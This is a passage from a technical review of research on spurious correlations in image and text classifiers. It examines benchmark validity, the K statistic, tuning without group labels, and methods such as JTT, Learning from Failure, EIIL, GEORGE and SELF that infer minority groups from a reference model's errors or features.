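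On Waterbirds and CelebA, the best methods that use group labels only for tuning score within a point of the best methods that also train on them. Removing the tuning labels lowers scores by about three points on each dataset, even with SAGE. These differences are rough, because Luo and colleagues copied the baseline scores from earlier papers and the "best of" rows combine different methods. Their version of MetaShift has cats and dogs on sofas, beds, benches and bikes, so its scores can't be compared with scores on the indoor-outdoor version.

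SAGE also has settings to choose, such as the number of generated images per cluster in the set used for the last layer. Luo and colleagues varied this number in a separate test that left out the extra training images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.1% with eight images, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16. A developer without group labels could not compute these scores and would need another reason to choose 12.

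### Eight examples in the smallest group

Most of these results come from datasets with dozens or thousands of annotated minority examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested what happens with far fewer. They had medical diagnosis in mind, where data are often scarce. Eight of their nine dataset versions have 1,000 images for training and validation together, and the smallest group in each has eight training images and two validation images.

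The tasks were to judge the brightness of a square against a varying background, smiles in CelebA photographs with a watermark added, blond hair in CelebA, cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals, and the maturity of ovarian follicles. For each version, they trained a small image network with ERM and tried to correct it with five methods:

- DFR and group DRO, with group labels.
- P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which use group labels to find the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the attribute. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalizes the network for responding to it.
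- CFKD, which uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct label really changed. If not, the altered picture joins the training set with its old label.

Averaging Delzer and Bender's results with true group labels over the nine versions gives the following accuracies.

| Method | Mean of the four groups | Worst group |
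|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

DFR and group DRO improved the networks much less than on the standard benchmarks, partly because of the experimental design. To give every method the same starting point, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that ERM had already trained, most of which fit their training data perfectly. DFR had no held-out data, so in most cases it reused 32 training images. The network usually classified all of them correctly, which left almost no loss to reduce. On the follicles, DFR had 93 images per group and the network still misclassified some of them. There, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method on that dataset.

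CFKD came first, but Bender helped to devise it, and the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on data with groups of equal size. CFKD itself needs no group labels, but they were needed to build the teacher's training set. In practice, a human expert would replace the teacher.

Delzer and Bender's most general finding was that validation scores used for tuning consistently overestimated test scores and sometimes favored the wrong setting. This can happen when a group has few validation images. With two images, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings, each of which gives a model that is right on 40% of the group. If the models' errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one model got both images right. The problem hurt the ClArC methods most, because they have many settings to search.

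Delzer and Bender also repeated the experiments with group labels guessed by SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the network's answers. Its labels were nearly perfect on the squares but too poor to use on four of the nine versions, including both versions of the blond hair task. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. Yet group DRO's worst-group accuracy on that task was 40.8% with the guessed labels and 4.8% with the true ones. They attribute such reversals to the tiny validation sets, so the results are not evidence that worse labels are better.

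### Labels in the test set

A method that uses no group labels in training or tuning is still scored using them. Assigning those labels requires deciding where one attribute value ends and the next begins. The watermarks in the smiling task range from fully transparent to fully opaque, and Delzer and Bender divide them at an opacity of 0.5. Photographs with watermark opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 look almost the same but count toward different groups.

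When Delzer and Bender ran SpRAy on the blond hair task, the clusters often followed background color instead of gender. They suspect that background color happened to correlate with hair color in their small sample, in which case the network may have relied on it. They could not measure accuracy by background color because CelebA has no labels for it. They computed the test score from groups of hair color and gender, so it might not have changed even if a method had stopped the network from relying on background color.

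## Whether the group benchmarks agree with one another

A method that ranks high on one group benchmark can rank low on another, which suggests that worst-group accuracy does not measure a single ability. Bell and colleagues took the scores that Yang and colleagues had published for about 20 methods and computed the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies for each pair of benchmarks. The correlation was only mild between Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset with 60 kinds of object in six contexts. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

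The methods' scores varied enough that near-ties did not make the rankings arbitrary. They averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement among the published WILDS results.

The disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ is less certain than it looks, because it comes from runs in which the methods had group labels. In Yang and colleagues' results without group labels, DFR was the best method on both datasets, at 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. Across the 17 methods, the correlation between the two sets of scores is +0.39, or −0.12 without DFR. With so few methods, neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

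DFR probably does poorly on NICO++ with group labels because it cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. The validation set has 8,726 photographs for up to 360 groups, or about 24 per group, so this leaves very little data for fitting a classifier with 60 classes. Without group labels, DFR balances the 60 classes instead and keeps far more photographs.

NICO++ scores are also coarse, because the worst group seems to have only a handful of test images. Bell and colleagues report 33.3% for group DRO and 35.6% for resampling. A gap of that size would appear if just one of three training runs classified two in five of the group's images correctly instead of one in three, so the ranking of the methods may depend on a few images.

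### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark that is supposed to test remedies for spurious correlations:

- **ERM failure.** A model trained with ERM must do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies, again measured by a standard deviation.
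- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

The last requirement needs a definition of similarity. Bell and colleagues argue that a spurious correlation makes a task harder to the extent that the attribute and label go together, the attribute is easy to learn, and the label is hard to learn. Mutual information captures only the first of these, so they propose a statistic that depends on the model:

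$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

X_WG and Y_WG are the inputs and labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a network trained with ERM, and M_RW is the same network trained with examples weighted by the inverse of their group's size. A high K means that the reweighted model assigns the worst group's correct labels much more probability than the ERM model does, which suggests that the correlation is a large part of what makes the group hard. A K near zero means that reweighting makes little difference, so any difficulty probably has another source. A negative K means that reweighting lowers the probability assigned to the correct labels.

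Suppose that the ERM model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 on every photograph in the group, and the reweighted model gives it 0.75. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.32, which is the K of Waterbirds. (The formula refers to the likelihood of the whole group, but the published values seem to be averages per example. Spread over the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set, a total of 2.39 would be an improvement of only about 1.3% per photograph.)

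To test K, Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They then built two datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds, which has urban and rural backgrounds, has the same K as Waterbirds, 1.32. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. It has the same mutual information as Waterbirds, but a simple classifier did no better than chance at telling the continents apart, and its K is only 0.22.

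| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
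| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

The last column shows how quickly agreement falls as the difference in K grows. For Waterbirds, the correlation with another benchmark drops by about 0.41 for each additional unit of difference in K.

### Which benchmarks fail, and why

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. The version that Bell and colleagues tested has no attribute labels, so its groups are its nine classes. Animals vs. Plants fails convergent validity, as it should, since its builders designed it to have no usable correlation. MultiNLI also fails convergent validity, although ERM's accuracy varies between its groups and methods score quite differently on it.

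Bell and colleagues stress that MultiNLI's failure is no criticism of the original dataset, which its creators built to test natural language inference across genres of text. Other researchers later split it by negation words and used it to compare remedies for spurious correlations. NICO++, with a K of −0.47, has a similar history. *NICO++* reports that, of the datasets compared, it had the smallest shift in how labels relate to images and the largest shift in the images themselves. Its builders saw this as an advantage for testing generalization to new contexts, but it makes the dataset a poor test of reliance on a spurious cue.

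The case against MultiNLI is weaker than the table suggests. Bell and colleagues say in a footnote that K values from BERT, which they used for text, cannot be compared with K values from ResNet-50, which they used for images. Only two of their benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments, are text, and fitting a slope for either one takes at least two others. The convergent validity of both therefore seems to rest on comparisons that the footnote rules out. Group DRO also had the best worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, 75.6%, so at least one method that uses the groups does well on the benchmark despite its negative K.

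Researchers still use MultiNLI to test remedies for spurious correlations, as Park and colleagues did in 2025. CelebA's validity scores are among the best, so Bell and colleagues object only to its gender label.

### What K may leave mixed together

Bell and colleagues describe K as the difficulty due to spurious correlation, but reweighting by group also corrects for unbalanced classes. A dataset with one rare label could have a high K even if the attribute gave no information about the label.

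CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays that a model sorts into "finding" and "no finding", with race and gender as the attributes. Its K of 1.35 is almost the same as that of Waterbirds, but in Yang and colleagues' results without group labels, balancing the classes helped much more on CheXpert. Sampling the two classes equally often raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3% on CheXpert, but by less than a point on Waterbirds.

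K may also make agreement between benchmarks partly automatic, because it measures how much one group-balancing method helps, and many of the methods that Bell and colleagues rank also balance groups or classes. Two benchmarks on which balancing helps a lot will tend to rank the same methods highest. The agreement is still informative, but it is weaker evidence than agreement with a measure unrelated to balancing.

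The choice of reference method matters less. When Bell and colleagues used group DRO in place of reweighting, the two versions of K had a correlation of 0.97. K also changed little with the learning rate and batch size. But K depends on the network by design, so the values in the table are for ResNet-50 and BERT, and a network with broader pretraining could have a different K on the same dataset.

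Benchmarks may also differ because of the spurious attribute itself. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that colored digits, CelebA and Waterbirds suit group-aware methods because their spurious signals are simple and shift strongly, and that the same methods can fail when the shift is subtler and has many dimensions. In its experiments on colored digits with 500 training examples, ERM classified 69.0% of the shifted test images correctly, compared with 82.0% for a model that could not see color. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90.0% and 93.0%. How well a benchmark separates methods therefore depends on the size of the training set as well as on the correlation.

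Delzer and Bender found that complex attributes hurt network performance less, and they give gender in the blond hair task as an example. This is hard to reconcile with CelebA having the highest K in the table, unless class imbalance contributes a lot to K. Their CelebA sample was also much smaller, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Someone picking a method for a new dataset could take the one with the best average over all benchmarks. Bell and colleagues suggest averaging only over valid benchmarks, or computing K for the new dataset and taking the best method on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested these strategies by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset, and added Dollar Street, a set of household photographs grouped by world region. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

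| New dataset | Average over all: group DRO | Average over valid: resampling | Closest benchmark's best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Colored digits | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
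| **Mean** | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

Bell and colleagues report that using the closest benchmark to choose a method gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie with resampling, and the margin on colored digits is a tenth of a point. On average, resampling did slightly better, because the closest-benchmark strategy lost nearly eight points on MetaShift. The closest valid benchmark to MetaShift was colored digits, which was not very close, with a K of 0.80 against 0.18 for MetaShift. The strategy might do better with more benchmarks to choose from, but this evidence does not show that it beats always resampling.

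The strategy also needs group labels, because computing K requires them in the training set to weight the examples and in the test set to find the worst group. A developer who has these labels could train several methods and compare their worst-group accuracies directly, so K mainly saves computing time. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements depend on well-defined attributes, and they leave benchmarks without attribute labels to later research. They also warn that a standard deviation is sensitive to outliers and that a benchmark may fail their particular test and still meet the requirement. They set no cutoffs. MetaShift counts as valid with a discriminative power of 2.95, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16.

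Bell and colleagues conclude that methods for removing spurious correlations may not be the right way to reduce the accuracy gap between regions in Dollar Street, because its K is low.

### Test sets on which the spurious cue still works

In domain generalization, a neighboring field, researchers train a model on data from some sources and test it on data from another, such as a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that in many such tests, models that do better on familiar data also do better on the new data. Some researchers have concluded that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and others, argues instead that the pattern appears because most of these test sets contain no shift in the spurious correlation that would hurt a model relying on it.

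An invented example shows how this can happen. One rule uses only the background and is right on 90% of the familiar photographs. Another uses only the bird and is right on 80% of photographs anywhere. In a new test set, the correlation is weaker and the background matches the bird 85% of the time, but the background rule is still more accurate, by 85% to 80%. The bird rule is more accurate only when the background matches less than 80% of the time.

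*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a test set is a reliable proxy for causal learning if the non-causal correlation reverses in it or becomes sufficiently weak relative to noise. The paper on misspecified benchmarks derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and shows that when they hold, the positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data disappears. Researchers can therefore check a test set by training many models and plotting their accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data. If the points lie on a rising line, the test set is misspecified for detecting reliance on spurious features. The absence of such a line does not guarantee a good test set, since other things can break the pattern.

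Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that researchers applied their conditions to datasets from two widely used suites, DomainBed and WILDS, and that most of the datasets still showed accuracy on the line. HAI gives the example of a model meant to detect collapsed lungs that picked up on the chest tubes doctors insert after diagnosis. If most patients with a collapsed lung also have tubes in the test images, the model will score well but would miss untreated patients. The researchers recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the correlation.

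Waterbirds easily meets this condition, since the background-only rule's accuracy falls from 95% on the training set to 50% on the test set. The criticism applies more to datasets such as FMoW. Lynch and colleagues had already complained in 2023 that its test images do not reverse a correlation in the training data.

### Finding the examples that an average hides

A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such examples with a method they named OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset on the familiar data and recorded which new examples each model classified correctly. An optimizer then chose a subset of a given size to minimize the correlation between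 accuracy on that subset and accuracy on the familiar data. They used some of the models to choose the subset and others to test it. The table lists the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | New examples | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumor slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
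| VLCS (objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumor slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in different styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on the full set of new X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 77%, where the models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs tended to show partly hidden animals or to be taken with infrared cameras, while the ones left out resembled the training data.

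An optimizer searching for a negative correlation may find one because of chance or wrong labels. To guard against chance, Salaudeen and colleagues tested on models not used in the selection. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the examples models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero, which they take as evidence that OODSelect does not simply pick hard or mislabeled examples.

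That last comparison does not fully rule out wrong labels. If an X-ray is mislabeled, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong, so accuracy on such images can fall as models improve. The examples misclassified most often include many that nearly every model gets wrong, and these cannot produce much correlation, positive or negative. Label errors could account for part of a small subset such as the one in PACS, but they could hardly account for most of the X-rays.

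## Inferring groups from a biased model's errors

OODSelect compares hundreds or thousands of trained models to find the examples that go against a correlation. Methods for training a robust classifier usually use only one extra network, the reference model. Researchers keep it simple or train it only briefly so that it relies on the spurious attribute. They then use its mistakes to estimate which examples belong to minority groups, without having to label or even name the attribute.

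### Training twice

The best-known method of this kind is Just Train Twice, or JTT. It has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for T steps, few enough that it does not fit every example.
2. Collect the training examples that this network classifies wrongly. They form the error set, E.
3. Train a new network on data in which each member of E appears λ times per epoch and every other example appears once.

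The new network therefore minimizes

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) builds on Sagawa and colleagues' observation that a network that cannot fit all its training data fits the common groups and leaves errors in the rare ones. The paper reports worst-group accuracies with every method tuned on annotated validation data.

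| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Share of the gap that JTT closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. The 95% it closes on CivilComments is less impressive because balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO there, and because group DRO had to train on four merged groups while the score used 16 overlapping ones.

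JTT computes the error set once and keeps it. Recomputing it from the new network's errors every 10 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.6% when it was recomputed every 50 epochs. This is probably because minority examples leave the set as soon as the new network classifies them correctly, and the network then starts misclassifying them again.

### Precision and recall of an error set

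An error set is a guess at which examples belong to minority groups. Its precision is the share of its examples that belong to those groups, and its recall is the share of all minority-group examples that it contains.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 bird photographs belong to minority groups. Another 20 are mislabeled, and 30 are hard to classify for other reasons, such as a scene that is half water and half land. The other 900 are ordinary. The table compares the errors of a briefly trained network, which relies on the background, with those of a network that trained for longer and learned some features of the birds themselves.

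| | Training set | Errors after brief training | Errors after longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority groups | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong label | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Merely difficult | 30 | 22 | 7 |
| Ordinary | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 80 | 30 |
| **Precision** | | 50% | 17% |
| **Recall** | | 80% | 10% |

Training the network for longer makes it a better classifier, but its errors become less useful for identifying the minority groups. If every error counts 20 times, the error set from brief training raises the minority groups' share of the training weight from 5% to 32%, and the share of wrongly labeled photographs from 2% to 14%. With the error set from longer training, these shares are 9% and 23%, so the wrongly labeled photographs outweigh the minority groups.

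*Just Train Twice* compares real error sets with the annotated groups. The "worst group" here is the one on which ERM has the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Precision for the worst group | Recall for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

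Recall is high except on MultiNLI, while precision is low everywhere. For Waterbirds, we can reconstruct the whole error set from the published figures. It has about 257 photographs: 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and four landbirds on land. For the two minority groups together, precision is about 46% and recall about 49%. More than half of the set comes from one majority group, waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in training.

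These majority examples are useful. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each error with a random example from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. JTT's gain on Waterbirds therefore depends on the mix of groups in the error set, and partly on the extra weight for the rarer label, but hardly at all on the particular photographs.

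*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives a formula for the precision we should expect. Let ρ be the share of training examples whose label agrees with the attribute, and suppose the reference model's answer follows the attribute in all but a share ε of cases. Then

$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

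With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, precision is 72% and recall is 98%. JTT's error set has much lower values, 46% and 49%, presumably because its reference model had already learned something about the birds. The formula also ignores mislabeled examples.

### Two networks side by side

Nam and colleagues based their method, Learning from Failure, on how the training loss changes over time. When the unwanted attribute was easier to learn than the label, the loss on examples that fit the correlation soon fell almost to zero. The loss on the exceptions first rose, and began to fall only after that. When the attribute was harder to learn than the label, the two losses followed almost the same curve.

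The method trains two networks at once. It pushes one of them, the biased network, toward easy examples with a modified loss,

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the standard loss, this multiplies each example's effect on the network by p^q. If q is 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its effect and one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The biased network therefore concentrates on what it already gets right, which early in training is mostly the easy attribute.

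The other network trains with the standard loss, but each example has the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where ℓ_B is the biased network's loss on the example and ℓ_D is the other network's. Suppose that a waterbird on water gets probabilities of 0.95 and 0.7 from the two networks for its correct label. Its losses are 0.05 and 0.36, and its weight is 0.13. A waterbird on land with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.77.

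On colored digits, with 99% of the training images following the correlation, ordinary training reached 50.3% accuracy on evenly mixed test images. Learning from Failure reached 74.0%, and group DRO, which used the color labels, reached 71.3%. On the CelebA groups that run against the correlation, accuracy was 52.5% with ordinary training, 81.2% with Learning from Failure, and 83.4% with group DRO.

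The modified loss was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with the standard loss instead, accuracy on the colored digits was 49.9%, no better than with ordinary training. The biased network had learned some of the digits along with the colors, so its losses no longer distinguished the exceptions.

### The split on which a model is least consistent

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from a requirement for data that come in several parts. Among examples to which a model gives the same output, the labels should have the same distribution in every part. Their method, EIIL, reverses this and looks for the two parts on which a reference model violates the requirement most:

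1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to part one, and adjust these probabilities until the violation is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model with a method that needs groups, such as group DRO, using the two parts as the groups.

In the earlier invented set, 900 of 1,000 birds appear on the expected background. A model that uses only the background outputs a probability of 0.9 for "waterbird" whenever it detects water. If the 900 matching photographs go in part one and the 100 exceptions in part two, then among the photographs with an output of 0.9, every bird in part one is a waterbird and none in part two is. The two parts differ as much as possible, and Creager and colleagues prove in general that this kind of split is the most inconsistent one for a model that uses only the spurious feature.

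Other splits can score equally well, as Creager and colleagues acknowledge for a simplified version of the search. If all waterbirds go in one part and all landbirds in the other, the photographs with an output of 0.9 are again all waterbirds in one part and all landbirds in the other. Training on that split would only balance the labels.

On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. On CivilComments, EIIL raised it from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for group DRO. EIIL's split of CivilComments separated the reference model's errors from its correct answers, as JTT does.

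### Clusters inside each class

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look for groups in a network's internal features instead of its errors. They argue that a network's answer depends only on these features, so if two kinds of waterbird had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. When it is less accurate on one kind, the distributions must differ, and a clustering algorithm may be able to separate the two kinds.

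Their method, GEORGE, trains a network with ERM, compresses the features from its next-to-last layer and clusters them within each class. The clusters then serve as the groups for group DRO. GEORGE also keeps the version of the network with the highest worst-cluster accuracy on the validation set, so it needs no group labels before the test.

In every run on Waterbirds, some cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but its precision could be as low as 19%. For blond men in CelebA, the figures were 88% and 14%, so up to six in seven people in that cluster could be women. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA.

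Sohoni and colleagues found that clustering features from a network pretrained on a very large image collection made a large difference on CelebA. Precision for blond men rose to 93%, recall fell to 68%, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. On the other datasets, the pretrained features gave worse results than the ERM network's own.

The clusters need not correspond to a spurious attribute. In 70% of the runs on photographs of skin lesions, GEORGE found a cluster of benign lesions in which at least 77% had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in the other clusters. This group is clinically important, but its lesions are probably hard to classify even for a model that doesn't use a shortcut.

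### Examples on which two models disagree

LaBonte and colleagues' method, SELF, uses disagreement between two versions of a network instead of error. It compares the outputs of a network trained with ERM and an earlier version of the same network on held-out examples. It requests class labels for the examples on which the outputs differ most, then finetunes only the last layer of the final network on them, with the classes balanced. It can work with as few as 20 labels.

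The table gives worst-group accuracy for different ways of selecting the examples. The last row shows the researchers' own version of deep feature reweighting, which uses group labels.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Errors of the final network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Disagreement with the earlier version | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
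| Balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Selection by disagreement comes close to balanced groups on all four datasets. Random selection also comes close on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and is within four points of disagreement on CelebA. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adjusting the last layer on held-out data with balanced classes. Disagreement improves most over random selection on MultiNLI, by 5.7 points.

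JTT selects the errors of an early network, which it assumes is more biased than a fully trained one. This fails on CivilComments, where LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy falls as training goes on. Selecting examples on which the early and fully trained versions disagree does not require knowing which is more biased. For a simple linear model, LaBonte and colleagues prove that the two versions disagree more on minority examples in either case.

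### The definition that these methods imply

Each method replaces a named attribute with a property of a network's behavior.

| Method | An attribute counts as spurious if |
|---|---|
| JTT | a briefly trained network relies on it and misclassifies the exceptions |
| Learning from Failure | it is easier to learn than the label |
| EIIL | the reference model relies on it, and its link to the label reverses in part of the data |
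| GEORGE | it separates a class into clusters with different accuracy |
| SELF | two versions of a network rely on it to different degrees |

JTT, Learning from Failure and, in practice, EIIL treat an attribute as spurious if a weak or early model learns it before the intended features. GEORGE and SELF rely on weaker assumptions, since GEORGE's clusters can form around any visible difference and the two versions of a network that SELF compares can disagree for many reasons.

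The shared definition refers to the network and how long it is trained, not to the classifier's purpose. According to Nam and colleagues, the human knowledge it requires is a yes-or-no judgment about whether the dataset's bias behaves in this way. Making that judgment takes far less work than labeling every photograph.

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to methods that treat simple features as spurious. Such a method may work when the task is to identify a colored digit, but it fails when the task is to name the color, because color, the simple feature, is then the right one to use.

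### Newer signals and tuning without group labels

JTT and Learning from Failure still need group labels to choose their settings, and researchers often use these labels to tune every method. In their comparison, Park and colleagues used true worst-group accuracy to choose the final version of even the methods that use no group labels in training. Some newer methods don't need group labels for tuning, and others change how they find the exceptions to the spurious correlation.

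Li and colleagues use distances. For each class, they average the features of its training examples. An example that lies closer to another class's average than to its own counts as a minority example. In their mathematical model, the core feature has strength 1 and the spurious feature has strength B, and this rule separates the groups exactly when

$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

B has to exceed 1.05 if 95% of the examples follow the correlation, and 1.41 if 75% do. Below the threshold, no example in the model is closer to the wrong average, and the method leaves the class unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore replace "easier to learn" with "stronger in the features". They report an average gain of 20 points in worst-group accuracy over ERM.

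In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) finds the exceptions after training, when the loss is low on every example and no longer separates them from the rest. The idea is that a network classifies most examples by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on them fragile. Kumar applies a fixed disturbance to every input and records which predictions flip. This takes two passes through the network per example and requires no group labels or choice of early stopping point. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups. The network's answers on wrongly labeled examples are probably just as fragile, since it also has to memorize those one by one.

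*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, from June 2026, builds the guessed groups into the classifier. After one to three epochs, it divides each class into an "easy" node for the examples the network gets right and a "hard" node for the ones it gets wrong. It then trains the network to assign each example to one of these nodes, and it can divide the nodes again. The predicted class is the class of the node the network assigns the example to. On Waterbirds, the hard nodes received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard node for blond people received 73% of the blond men.

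To tune without group labels, the method sorts the validation examples by predicted node, computes the accuracy in each node from the first division, and takes the lowest. The method uses this pseudo-group score to choose the hyperparameters, when to stop training, and whether to divide the nodes again. The table compares the score with true worst-group accuracy. The rank correlation shows how closely the two measures agree when ranking the versions of a network saved during training, with 1 meaning they give the same order.

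| Dataset | Rank correlation with the true score | Pseudo-group score, validation | True worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| Colored digits | 0.90 | 79.2% | 72.3% |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| Digits with few 8s | 0.43 | 78.1% | 94.4% |

The pseudo-group score can be 16 points too low or 7 points too high, so it is not useful for estimating worst-group accuracy, though it is useful for choosing between versions of a network. GEORGE's cluster score was too high for the ERM network on CelebA, at 56.7% when the true worst-group accuracy was 40.3%.

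There are two reasons to be cautious about the pseudo-group score. Each node determines the predicted class, so accuracy within a node is a form of precision, whereas worst-group accuracy is a form of recall. The rank correlations also come from following networks through training, so they do not show that the score ranks different hyperparameters equally well. Still, the method reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without using group labels before the test. JTT reached 86.7% and 81.1% using validation data with group labels.

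A good result without group labels can also depend on the validation set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tunes one version of its method by average accuracy. That version reached 89.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.9% for the version that uses group labels. But the Waterbirds validation set is balanced between backgrounds, and the study limits its conclusion to validation data that are representative of the test data.

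### When the reference model is a poor guide

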